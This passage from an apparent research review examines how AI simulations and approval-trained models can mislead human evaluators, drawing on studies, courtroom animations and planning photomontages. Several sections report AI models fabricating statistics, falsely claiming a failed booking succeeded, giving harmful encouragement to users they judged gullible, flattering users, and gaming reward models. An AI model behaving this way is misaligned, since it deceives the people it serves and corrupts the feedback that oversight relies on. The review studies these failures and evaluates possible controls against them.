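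Deciding which of two omelettes looks more like a cat is also very different from judging a society, because it involves no values and little thought. Veerabadran and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such alterations can make a person look more trustworthy. An hour of video at 60 frames a second contains 216,000 frames, and none of these experiments tested whether tiny biases in each frame would add up or cancel out.

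Visible changes may matter more. *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep et al., 2026) used AI to improve pictures of products, houses, hotels and job candidates over several rounds. An AI judge compared two versions and explained its choice, a language model turned the explanation into editing instructions, and an image model applied them. The instructions were to change things like lighting, framing and background while keeping the product, building or person the same. The edits made AI models more likely to choose the item and also significantly shifted people's choices in online experiments with 154 participants.

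This comes close to measuring a presentation gain for still pictures, though a statistically significant effect on people isn't necessarily a large one. It also suggests a way around the shortage of human ratings of simulations. Dezfouli and colleagues had to build their simulated player from records of people's choices, but Cherep and colleagues used an existing AI model as the judge, and their results carried over to people to some extent.

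### Memories of what the evaluator saw

An evaluator who rates a future after her visit has to rely on memory. *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2024) tested whether AI-edited media can change what people remember seeing. Two hundred people viewed 24 photographs, played Pac-Man for two minutes, then viewed a second set. Depending on the group, the second set contained the original photographs, edited versions, or five-second videos generated from either. The edits included removing signs of melting ice and adding a military vehicle. Participants then answered questions about the original photographs.

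| Second set | False memories (out of 12) | Correct answers (out of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 2.3 | 7.9 |
| Videos of the originals | 2.8 | 7.0 |
| Edited photographs | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| Videos of edited photographs | 4.6 | 5.3 |

People who saw videos of edited photographs had about twice as many false memories as the control group. They were also more confident in those memories, averaging 5.4 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.5 for the control group. Turning edited photographs into videos significantly reduced correct answers, but the researchers report that it did not significantly increase false memories.

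Some of the gap may exist because the control group saw the originals twice, which probably refreshed their memories. No group went without a second viewing. Participants may also have remembered both versions and confused which came first. Many got the originals wrong even though they knew the second set had been through an AI filter. There was no unlabelled group, so there is no way to tell whether the label helped.

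A simulation could produce the same confusion without anyone editing a photograph. A world model may regenerate a place when the user returns to it, as Gao and colleagues found with their system. An evaluator might see a queue outside the hospital, return to find the pavement empty, and remember only the empty pavement when she gives her rating. If training rewards high ratings, it could favour second versions that look better than the first.

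Text can also create false memories. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite a replication of the "Lost in the Mall" study, in which researchers suggested to people that they had once got lost in a shopping mall as children. About 35% later reported a false memory of it. In another study they cite, half the participants developed a full or partial false memory after seeing a fake childhood photograph and doing guided imagery exercises over three interviews. The two studies' procedures differed too much to show that pictures work better than words.

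## Training experiments with models rewarded for human approval

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers set out to influence people. Sabour and colleagues gave their assistant hidden instructions, and Dezfouli and colleagues rewarded their adversary whenever a player picked the target. Developers who use approval training usually just want good answers, and they reward whatever people rate highly. Researchers have tested, mostly with text, whether rewarding approval is enough to produce misleading presentations.

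In an early example from 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots on people's choices between short video clips. One robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place itself between the object and the camera instead. People watching the clips saw the scene from only one angle, so they thought the hand had grasped the object.

### Wrong answers that people accept

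*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for a similar effect in ordinary approval training, using two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a short program.

Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program, which they could run and test. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

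As usual in approval training, the reward came from a stand-in for people's ratings. For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One imitated earlier human judgments of similar arguments, and the other imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' replies. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded each program for passing the two easiest available tests. A pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few easy tests of their own.

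| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs they accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. Evaluators of the model trained with the task-specific reward were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance when there are two answers to choose from.

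The flawed reward seems to be responsible. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its wrong outputs misled people far less often. The evaluators hadn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both times and wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs.

The trained model argued for wrong answers more consistently. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, it supported its choice with convincing invented statistics or with fragments picked from the passage. Its programs also became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58% for the untrained model's, but only the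 trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote.

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read one, so the evaluators probably relied heavily on the parts the model mentioned. A visitor to a simulated future would similarly rely on what the model presented. People with more time might have caught more errors, but Wen and colleagues didn't test this. They also used small models, with about seven billion parameters.

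A later study of language models' disregard for truth, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), measured how much different misleading habits reduced the value of users' decisions. Paltering, which means misleading people with true but selective statements, did about as much harm as unverified claims before approval training and became more harmful afterwards. Paltering is close to selective sampling. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) adds a theoretical account of how patterns in preference data can bias the reward and then the model's behaviour.

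### Learning which users to mislead

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In some conversations, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the tool it used returned an error. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see the tool, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

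In other experiments, users talked about personal problems, such as a temptation to use drugs. Williams and colleagues made only 2% of these users likely to reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from background details and gave them such encouragement, while still giving the other 98% suitable advice. It did so even when the details didn't say that those users were gullible.

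An average presentation gain could hide this behaviour. If a presenter raised the ratings of 2% of evaluators by five points on a ten-point scale and left the other ratings unchanged, the average gain would be only 0.1 points. An auditor who tested 50 randomly chosen evaluators would have a 36% chance of missing all the susceptible ones.

Williams and colleagues point out that a model normally knows nothing about the paid annotators who rate its outputs, so it can't tailor its behaviour to each one, except when the annotators talk with the model themselves. This exception would also cover evaluators in an interactive simulation, because they reveal something about themselves whenever they speak or turn to look at something.

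Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and both worked poorly. Adding safety examples to the training data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data, although it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies in the booking task, but the chatbot began to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. A filter that removed false scenes from a simulation could similarly lead the generator to present a misleading selection of true ones.

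All the users in this study were simulated, and the researchers wrote the prompts that made some of them reward bad behaviour. The study therefore shows what a model can learn from such users but doesn't measure how many real people resemble them. Conversations of up to ten turns didn't produce significantly more harm than shorter ones, apparently because training became unstable. Training might also become unstable for a generator that had to learn from one rating at the end of an hour-long visit.

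### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then one of the chatbot's models, that the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

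The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI made the changes at the same time, nobody can say how much of the problem came from the ratings.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The results of its automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. Users' approval was poor evidence that the model was safe to release, because the model had been trained partly to increase that approval.

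In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The software developer Simon Willison, in his own *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". An obvious response is to ask people for ratings later, when they know how things turned out.

### Rating advice after seeing the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed doing this with simulated outcomes. RLHS stands for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, and it works as follows:

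1. An AI assistant advises a user.
2. The user acts on the advice, for instance by buying something.
3. A world model (here a language model that predicts consequences) simulates what happens next.
4. The evaluator sees the outcome and only then gives feedback on the assistant.

An evaluator who rates advice immediately has to predict where it will lead, and the assistant can influence that prediction by sounding optimistic. Liang and colleagues call the predicted value the foresight value. The hindsight value is based on outcomes that a world model simulates, so the evaluator doesn't have to predict them.

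The experiments tested the method in shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. In each setting, the assistant could see a table of the options' features, but the user could not. A shopper might want the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Buying nothing was worth 0, and buying a product without the required feature was worth −1. Buying one with the feature was worth the lowest price of any product that had it, divided by the price paid.

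A larger language model played the user, simulated the outcomes and gave the feedback. The table shows the shopping results for one small assistant, with ratings rescaled from −1 to 1. DPO trains a model directly on a fixed set of comparisons, while PPO has the model generate new replies and scores them with a reward model.

| Training | When the evaluator gave feedback | Average rating | Average true value |
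|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Only unsuitable purchases have a negative value, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of the users bought something that did not meet their requirement. They still gave almost perfect ratings. Immediate feedback also raised ratings and reduced true value in the restaurant and course settings, while hindsight feedback improved true value in both.

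Liang and colleagues then tested two trained shopping assistants on 200 people, with 100 using each. Participants rated the assistant, learned whether any product they had bought met the requirement, and rated the assistant again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
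| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so people could not use them to tell the good assistant from the bad one. The study shows that hindsight training produced a better assistant. Because the outcomes participants saw were correct, it does not show how people react to a simulator that may be wrong.

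The feedback used in training also came from a simulated evaluator rather than from people. Liang and colleagues compared the evaluator's choices with the majority choice of 30 people in each of ten scenarios, and they matched every time. With only ten scenarios, the true rate of agreement could still be as low as about 70%.

### What the theorem proves

The theorem concerns an evaluator who sees only the first N steps of two outcomes, a and b, and picks the one she prefers. She doesn't always pick the better one, but the larger the difference in value, the more likely she is to do so. The probability that she picks a lies between the values of

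σ(β[R(a) − R(b) − ε]) and σ(β[R(a) − R(b) + ε])

where

ε = γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

R is the full value of an outcome, including the part the evaluator doesn't see. The function σ turns a difference in value into a probability, and β measures how reliably she picks the better outcome. Each step is worth between r_min and r_max, and γ, a number below 1, is the weight of each step relative to the one before. The error term ε is the most that the unseen steps could add to or subtract from the difference in value.

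If each step is worth between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.9, ε is 18 when N is 0, about 6.3 when N is 10, and about 0.09 when N is 50. If γ is 0.99, ε falls below 0.1 only after more than 750 steps. A short simulation may therefore be enough to evaluate a television, but not a society in which later years matter almost as much as early ones.

The theorem shows that the error from stopping early shrinks as the simulation gets longer. It assumes that the steps the evaluator sees are the right ones, and does not account for who chose or simulated them.

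### The assumption about the simulator

Liang and colleagues say that the benefit of hindsight holds even when the outcomes come from the AI's own world model. This claim depends on an assumption outside the theorem, that the world model's errors are independent of what the assistant tells the user. The assistant would then gain nothing by distorting the simulated outcomes. They suggest that one way to ensure this independence is to leave the conversation out of the world model's prompt, so that an assistant's praise for a television, for example, can't improve the simulated television.

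Liang and colleagues also tested the claim with the assistant's own model as the simulator, and the true value was still positive (last row of the first results table). But they collected the comparisons before training the assistant on them, so training couldn't change the outcomes behind them. They didn't train the simulator on the ratings in any of their experiments.

An invented example shows what could happen if someone did. Suppose that the assistant can recommend an expensive television that meets the user's requirement, worth 0.6 to her, or a cheap one that doesn't, worth −1. If the cheap one did meet the requirement, it would be worth 1. The simulator shows it doing so with probability q, and the evaluator rates what she sees. Her expected rating for the bad recommendation is

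q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

With an accurate simulator, q is close to 0, so the bad recommendation gets about −1 and the good one is rated much higher. If training on the ratings can also change the simulator, training will tend to raise q, because each increase of 0.1 adds 0.2 to the expected rating. Once q passes 0.8, the bad recommendation gets the higher rating, and the evaluator has approved bad advice because of what she saw in the simulation.

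The assumption therefore fails when the simulator is trained on the rating, and so does the argument that hindsight removes the incentive to mislead. Leaving the conversation out of the prompt wouldn't help, because training changes the model's parameters, which affect every simulation it produces. Developers could also train the simulator unintentionally. If one model is both assistant and simulator, and developers keep generating outcomes with its latest version, any update to the assistant also changes the simulator. These changes won't necessarily make the assistant look better, but training would tend to keep those that do. Separating the simulator from the reward would restore the assumption.

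A fixed simulator can still cause a milder problem. It will overestimate some products by mistake, and an assistant trained on the resulting ratings may learn to recommend them, much as an unrestricted search could find a siren world that nobody designed. The results in the first table fit this, though weakly. The average rating was 0.23 above the true value with the larger simulator and 0.37 above it with the assistant's own, less accurate model.

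Omissions can also distort evaluators' judgments. Liang and colleagues report a case in which a user wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant trained on hindsight feedback told her that only a $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. During training, evaluators saw the outcome only for the product the user had bought, so the assistant had little reason to mention cheaper alternatives. An evaluator who visits one simulated future would likewise not find out what else had been possible.

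### People rating simulated behaviour

An earlier paper, *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019), describes ReQueST, a method that collects human ratings of simulated behaviour but does not train the simulator on them. ReQueST learns a simulator from recorded behaviour, generates hypothetical clips and asks a user to label what happens as good, unsafe or neutral. The labels train a reward model, which an agent then uses to plan its actions.

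ReQueST shows the user clips that the reward model predicts she will like, clips that it predicts she will dislike, and clips that are unfamiliar or whose rating is uncertain. The purpose of this selection is to find the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model gives a high score to driving off the road, ReQueST will tend to generate a clip of a car doing that, and the user can correct the score. In a simple navigation task, agents trained this way never entered a trap that caught agents trained by earlier methods 75% of the time.

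The clips had to be understandable as well as informative. Reddy and colleagues could have ReQueST generate unlikely events or restrict it to realistic ones. Realistic clips worked best in a car-racing game. The navigation task required unrealistic ones because the researchers had put the agent's final starting point somewhere it would rarely have visited. Simulated users provided all the labels.

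*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the work with real people and a simple 3D world in which an agent had to collect apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the world so that a neural network could learn to simulate it. Contractors rated 700 simulated clips by drawing a curve to show how well things were going at each moment, which took only ten hours in total.

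The agent trained with ReQueST collected two of the three apples on average. A standard agent, which learned by trial and error in the real version of the world, got all three but fell off more than 900 times in training. ReQueST reduced unsafe incidents by a factor of 3 to 20, and those in training came from mistakes by the contractors who explored the world.

This is the closest of these experiments to experiential feedback, since human contractors rated scenes from a learned, first-person simulation. But they had instructions to rate the distance to the nearest apple and any danger, and each clip lasted less than a second. Rating a clip took 50 to 90 seconds, depending on which of Rahtz and colleagues' figures is used, so the contractors spent at least 60 times as long judging each clip as it lasted. A visitor to a simulated town would have to form an opinion while the simulation was still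 running.

Rahtz and colleagues also assume that people can recognise an unsafe state when they see one, though they warn that this may not hold for future AI systems. The assumption is reasonable when the danger is a cliff edge. But if a society's problems lie outside the scenes shown, ReQueST's search for highly rated clips would produce attractive scenes that the evaluator has no reason to mark down.

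### Video generators trained on preference scores

Developers now also train image and video generators for human approval, using scores from a model that predicts people's preferences. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, reports that generators often exploit these scores by producing high-contrast artefacts, repetitive textures or physically implausible motion. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that their outputs become less varied. One cause of the visual flaws is that a single score for a whole picture may not penalise a fault in one corner.

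Different rewards produce different faults. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes research in which rewards for beauty produced oversaturated colours and extreme contrast, while rewards for following the prompt distorted objects. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), a separate quality score rose with the reward early in training, then levelled off or fell. The reward model also gave higher scores to pictures with people in them, and the generator sometimes added people the prompt hadn't mentioned. In a simulated future, the same bias could add shoppers to a high street that was meant to be empty.

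These findings show a loss of accuracy, but often not a gain in appeal. *Step Back to Move Forward* (2026) compared a standard training method, which produced strange lighting and exaggerated highlights, with one designed to avoid such faults. The standard method earned slightly higher reward scores, but human raters preferred the alternative's image quality in 69% of comparisons and its look in 68%. The standard method had exploited the reward model, which was supposed to imitate human tastes, without producing images that people preferred.

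Wen and colleagues distinguish between text models that fool only the reward model and those that also fool people. With pictures, a person can reject the bad output of a generator that fools only the reward model. A generator that also fools people is more dangerous and harder to produce. Most of the known faults in video fool only the reward model. This may change as reward models get better at predicting people's preferences, because the remaining ways to fool them will increasingly fool people too.

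Better reward models could also make videos more accurate. *SoliReward* (2025) aims to make video reward models less vulnerable to inconsistent labels and exploitation, and its human evaluations include physical plausibility. *Video Generation Models* (2026), another survey, cites several methods that reward physical consistency directly. *WorldPhy* (2026) presents a reward model for physical plausibility. On videos from generators it hadn't been trained on, the model predicted people's preferences in 38 of 50 pairs, or 76%, with a margin of error of more than ten percentage points.

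In one case, the training seems to have worked as intended. *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (2026) trained models to write code for physics animations. Three AI judges answered 4 to 12 questions about each video, and their majority verdict set the reward. People agreed with the judges on 86.9% of the largest model's outputs, and the researchers found no clear evidence that this model was exploiting the reward. Specific questions with checkable answers probably leave less room for exploitation than a general question about which video is better.

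Physical plausibility is only a small part of what an evaluator needs, however. A video of a busy market can obey the laws of motion perfectly even if the market is forecast to close.

None of these experiments trains a generator of immersive simulations of the future on human approval and then measures how badly people misjudge those futures. Such an experiment may exist in a neighbouring field such as game design or advertising. Wen and colleagues came closest to measuring this misjudgment, because they knew the right answers, but their evaluators read text. The video experiments trained a generator on human approval, but they measured picture quality, and the videos weren't based on a forecast that they could misrepresent.

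## Courts and planning offices, where interested parties build the simulation

For decades, lawyers and property developers have used simulations to persuade people. A lawyer may show a jury an animation of a crash, and a developer may show a planning committee a picture of a proposed tower. Nobody trains these simulations on evaluators' approval, but whoever pays for one gains from a particular decision, so courts and planning offices have had to work out how far to trust them. Psychologists have also tested some of them on mock jurors, volunteers who judge an invented case.

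### Animations and mock jurors

In the best-known experiments, Kassin and Dunn (1997) asked mock jurors whether a man had slipped or jumped from a roof. *Animating justice?*, from the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, describes how his body lay 5 to 10 feet from the building in some versions and 20 to 25 feet away in others. Some jurors only heard testimony about the distance, and others also saw a computer animation. A neutral animation brought their judgments closer to the physical evidence. An animation of the plaintiff's theory that he had slipped led more of them to draw conclusions that contradicted the evidence.

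The distance matters because it depends on how fast the man was moving when he left the roof. A fall from a 20-metre roof, for example, takes about two seconds. To land 20 to 25 feet away, he would have had to leave the edge at 3 to 3.8 metres a second, which is a run. Landing 5 to 10 feet away requires no more than walking pace. Few people work this out in their heads, so an animation of a man slipping and landing far from the wall can look plausible.

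Comparing the neutral and partisan animations gives an approximate presentation gain. The experiments don't give a matching figure for words, so they can't determine the format difference.

In a later experiment, *Technology on trial*, 238 students read a transcript of a fictitious murder trial and heard the defendant's account on its own, with still images, or with an animation. The odds of acquittal were about five times as high with the animation as in the other two conditions (an odds ratio of 5.08). An increase of that size would raise an acquittal rate of 30% to 69%. The effect appeared whether or not other testimony supported the defendant's story.

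By a standard conversion, this equals about 0.9 standard deviations, roughly nine times the advantage that political video had over its transcript. The setting probably explains some of the difference, because the jurors were deciding whether to believe one man about one event, and the prosecution had no animation of its own.

Animation can also strengthen hindsight bias, the tendency to see a past event as more predictable than it was. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Computer animations used in court colored by bias, researchers say* describes a study of 117 students, which found that movement and timing in an animation could double the hindsight bias already known from text and diagrams. Neal Roese, one of the psychologists, said that animation also made jurors "more punitive". An evaluator who watches a simulation of one possible future might similarly come to think that it was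 always the likely one.

Other experiments found that animation had no effect or a helpful one. Dunn, Salovey and Feigenson (2006) found that animation influenced mock jurors in a case about a plane crash but not in one about a car accident. One possible reason is that most people know how cars move and can check an animation against their own experience. Evaluators have no experience of a society decades away to check a simulation against. In another study, summarised by the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, people remembered the material best over two weeks when they had seen an animation together with expert testimony.

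Researchers have tested virtual reality less. In *Bringing the Jury to the Scene of the Crime* (Reichherzer et al., 2021), 30 people viewed a simulated hit-and-run scene either in a headset or in photographs. The headset group mostly agreed on the more serious verdict, death by dangerous driving, while the photograph group split almost evenly. A faithful reconstruction may lead people to agree by helping them understand the scene better, but a slanted one could also make them agree, so agreement doesn't show that a verdict is accurate.

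### Errors that jurors can't see

An animation that faithfully depicts a party's account can still mislead if the account is wrong. At the Italian trial over the murder of the British student Meredith Kercher, prosecutors showed an animated reconstruction. According to The Conversation's *Computer-generated images influence trial results*, the successful appeal by Amanda Knox and Raffaele Sollecito cast doubt on the animation's validity because the forensic evidence behind it was flawed. Italy's highest court definitively cleared both of the murder in 2015. Jurors could not have found the flaw by watching the animation more carefully, so they needed someone to challenge the forensic work.

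An animation's viewpoint can also mislead. Visual Expert, a consultant's website, discusses an animation of a truck driver approaching a car stopped in the road. Drivers use size to judge distance, so a small car can seem further away than it is. They also react late because they don't expect the car to be stationary. Neither effect is obvious to someone watching the animation, who may conclude that the driver had plenty of time. Slow motion can also bias judgment, because it makes harmful acts look more deliberate.

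### What US evidence rules require

How a US federal court treats a simulation depends partly on its purpose. If a lawyer offers a generated video of a crash as evidence, Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets the judge exclude it when certain dangers substantially outweigh its value as proof. The dangers include unfair prejudice, confusing or misleading the jury, and wasting time. Evidence is unfairly prejudicial when it tends to push jurors to decide on an improper basis, often an emotional one.

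Under Rule 403, a judge can exclude the video for misleading the jury only if that danger substantially outweighs its value as evidence. A video that misleads about as much as it informs doesn't meet that test.

The lawyer may instead want the video only to help jurors follow a witness's explanation. The *Report of the Judicial Conference Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure* (Judicial Conference of the United States, 2023) distinguishes such illustrative aids from demonstrative evidence, which a court admits as proof. Under Rule 107, in force since 1 December 2024, a judge may allow an illustrative aid unless the same kinds of danger substantially outweigh its usefulness in helping jurors understand. *How New Rule On Illustrative Aids Is Faring In Federal Courts* (Glover, Patel and Yu, 2025) notes that lawyers increasingly use computer simulations as aids.

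An illustrative aid isn't evidence, so jurors can't have it while they deliberate unless all parties agree or the judge finds good cause (American Association for Justice, *Rule Changes Effective Dec. 1, 2024*, 2024). The aid must also go into the record when practicable, so that an appeal court can see what the jury saw. Jurors who can't replay a video during deliberations can still remember it.

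An early draft of Rule 107 would also have required lawyers to give the other side advance notice of their aids, allowing opponents time to find faults in a simulation. Minutes published by U.S. Courts record objections that lawyers sometimes create aids on the spot, and that showing an opponent the aids for a closing argument could reveal their strategy. The drafters removed the requirement, and judges now decide whether to order notice. Trial Magazine credits the change to the American Association for Justice, an organisation of trial lawyers, and its members, who would have had to follow the rule.

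### The unfinished rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 already requires an expert witness who relies on an AI system to use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the case. The rule doesn't clearly apply when a party presents AI output without an expert. In a paper abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

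The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the federal rules, proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The rule would have applied the reliability standards for experts to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert. Steptoe's *AI In The Courtroom* (2026) opens its discussion of the proposal with the example of a chart, report or video reconstruction created entirely by AI.

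The committee published the draft for comment in August 2025. Its chair describes the response as mixed in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). Most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Some wanted to wait for real problems, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that such evidence was already reaching criminal trials. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* also reports concerns that poorer parties could not afford the technical experts they would need.

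In May 2026, the committee revised the draft but did not recommend adopting it. The new version covers artificial intelligence specifically, ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence, and requires reasonable notice to the other side. An explanatory note lists questions for the judge:

- Were the inputs good enough, and did the training data represent the people involved in the case?
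- Has anyone validated the system in similar circumstances?
- What records does the system keep or delete, and can someone reproduce or audit its output?
- Have independent evaluators tested the system, and can they and the opponent get access to it?
- Does the opponent have enough information about how and why it works?

Under Furman's draft note, judges should in most cases reject the evidence if nobody can explain how the system reached its result. A party could still persuade the judge by having an expert explain how the system was trained and show, for example through validation studies, that it rarely makes mistakes. This approach suits a system that compares fingerprints, because researchers can test it on prints from known people, but it would be harder to use for a one-off reconstruction of a crash that nobody filmed.

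The draft also seems to leave out simulations used only as illustrative aids, because it covers evidence and, under Rule 107, an illustrative aid isn't evidence. A generated video used this way would have to pass Rule 107's balancing test but not the proposed reliability test.

The rule's future is uncertain. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Expert panellists at an October meeting struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project.

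### Seeing the instructions behind the output

Some courts have begun to consider whether opponents may see the instructions an expert gave an AI system. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes a Texas case about a deadly factory explosion in 2020. During the deposition of an engineer serving as an expert for the manufacturer 3M, his side produced about 350 pages of his ChatGPT history, which included a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The jury later assigned 30% of the fault to 3M and returned a verdict of $61.5 million, though nobody can tell how much the chat history contributed.

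An opponent who saw only the finished report could have disputed its claims one by one, but the request revealed the report's purpose. The instructions used to generate a simulation could be just as revealing, for example if a lawyer had asked for a version of the crash in which the driver looked careless.

The court in Texas did not order that disclosure. In a separate case against Shell Oil, a federal magistrate judge ordered a party to hand over its expert's prompts, treating them as part of her method, but the order is on hold while a district judge reviews it. The Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) describes a broader proposal in Ontario that would require disclosure of the AI system, its training methods and the prompts. In November 2026, the proposal was awaiting approval from the province's attorney general.

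### Pictures of buildings that don't exist yet

A planning committee has a harder task than a jury in one respect, because the event it is judging hasn't happened. But if the developer gets permission and builds, anyone can later compare the picture with the result. *What you see is not always what you get* (Downes and Lange, 2015) made this comparison for landscape and architectural projects and found that the finished places did not always match the pictures.

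Such a mismatch doesn't prove that the developer meant to mislead. A picture may show mature trees that will take 30 years to grow, or the owner may switch to cheaper materials after getting permission. To tell such cases from deliberate deception, an investigator would need a record of what the designer knew when making the picture. The comparison also comes too late to change the original decision, although it can discourage exaggeration if the same firm wants permission again.

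*Guidance for crystal ball gazers* (Sheppard, 2001) proposed a code of ethics for people who make these pictures. Under the code, they would ask the community which viewpoints matter, offer a reasonable choice of views and conditions, disclose how uncertain the picture is, document how they made it, and check it against the finished project. They would also avoid sales techniques and would not seek a particular reaction from viewers. The proposal had no legal force, and a developer who wants permission has an obvious reason to seek a particular reaction.

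Scotland's nature agency, NatureScot, goes further in its guidance *Visual Representation of Wind Farms* (2017). Under this guidance, developers agree the viewpoints with the planning authority instead of choosing them alone. They take photographs with a 50-millimetre lens on a full-frame camera, because a wide-angle lens makes things look smaller. The main photomontages, which add the planned turbines to a photograph, are 820 millimetres wide and cover a horizontal angle of 53.5 degrees.

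An accurate photomontage can still make turbines look small, which is why these measurements matter. An 820-millimetre image with that angle has the correct perspective from about 81 centimetres away, roughly arm's length. The table shows the printed height of a 150-metre-tall turbine five kilometres away.

| Horizontal angle shown | Width of the image | Height of the turbine on paper |
|---|---|---|
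| 53.5° | 820 mm | 24 mm |
| 90° | 820 mm | 16 mm |
| 90° | 390 mm | 7 mm |

The turbine's position and proportions could be correct in all three images, so checking them against the design would reveal no error. A viewer could correct the last image by holding it 25 centimetres from her eyes, but few people would know to do this. A fixed format prevents the developer from choosing the flattering size.

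Even a photomontage that follows the guidance is incomplete, because a still image doesn't show turning blades and records only one set of weather and light conditions. But a fixed format makes pictures of different wind farms easier to compare, since differences in the turbines' apparent size are more likely to come from the projects themselves.

### How approval training differs

Courts and planning offices can examine each simulation slowly because they deal with relatively few. If training used 10,000 simulations and each got a one-day hearing, the hearings would take 40 years at 250 working days a year. Developers would have to automate most of the checks or examine only a sample.

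In court, the opposing side also has a reason to look for mistakes. The other driver's lawyer wants to know why the animation starts two seconds before the crash instead of ten, and she can hire someone to find out. In ordinary approval training, an evaluator gives a rating and moves on, and nobody else at the session gains by showing that the presentation misled her.

People who make courtroom simulations also learn much more slowly than a trained system would. A lawyer gets one verdict per trial and may never learn whether the animation affected it, while a generator could receive thousands of ratings and adjust after each batch. Mock-jury experiments may therefore understate what such a generator could do. Courts have little recorded experience with disputes over generated media. In the survey that Baker Botts cites, only 15 of 931 judges reported a challenge over a deepfake, meaning fabricated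 media that someone passes off as real.

The most important difference is what people can check the simulation against. A court considers a past event that may have left physical evidence, such as the distance between a body and a building. Planners can visit the site before they decide, and anyone can photograph the finished project. An evaluator judging a society 50 years ahead has no physical evidence of it, and people could compare the simulation with the real society only decades after her rating was used to train the system. If people rejected that future because of the simulation, they could never make the comparison.

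## Controls and how to test them

Courts and planning offices limit what interested parties can do with a simulation by letting opponents object, prescribing its format and keeping records. Developers can use similar controls in approval training. They can also change what they reward the AI system for, whereas a court can't change a lawyer's incentives in this way. Most of the evidence for these controls comes from text or neighbouring fields, so it is uncertain how well they would work for immersive simulations.

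### Separating the generator from the reward

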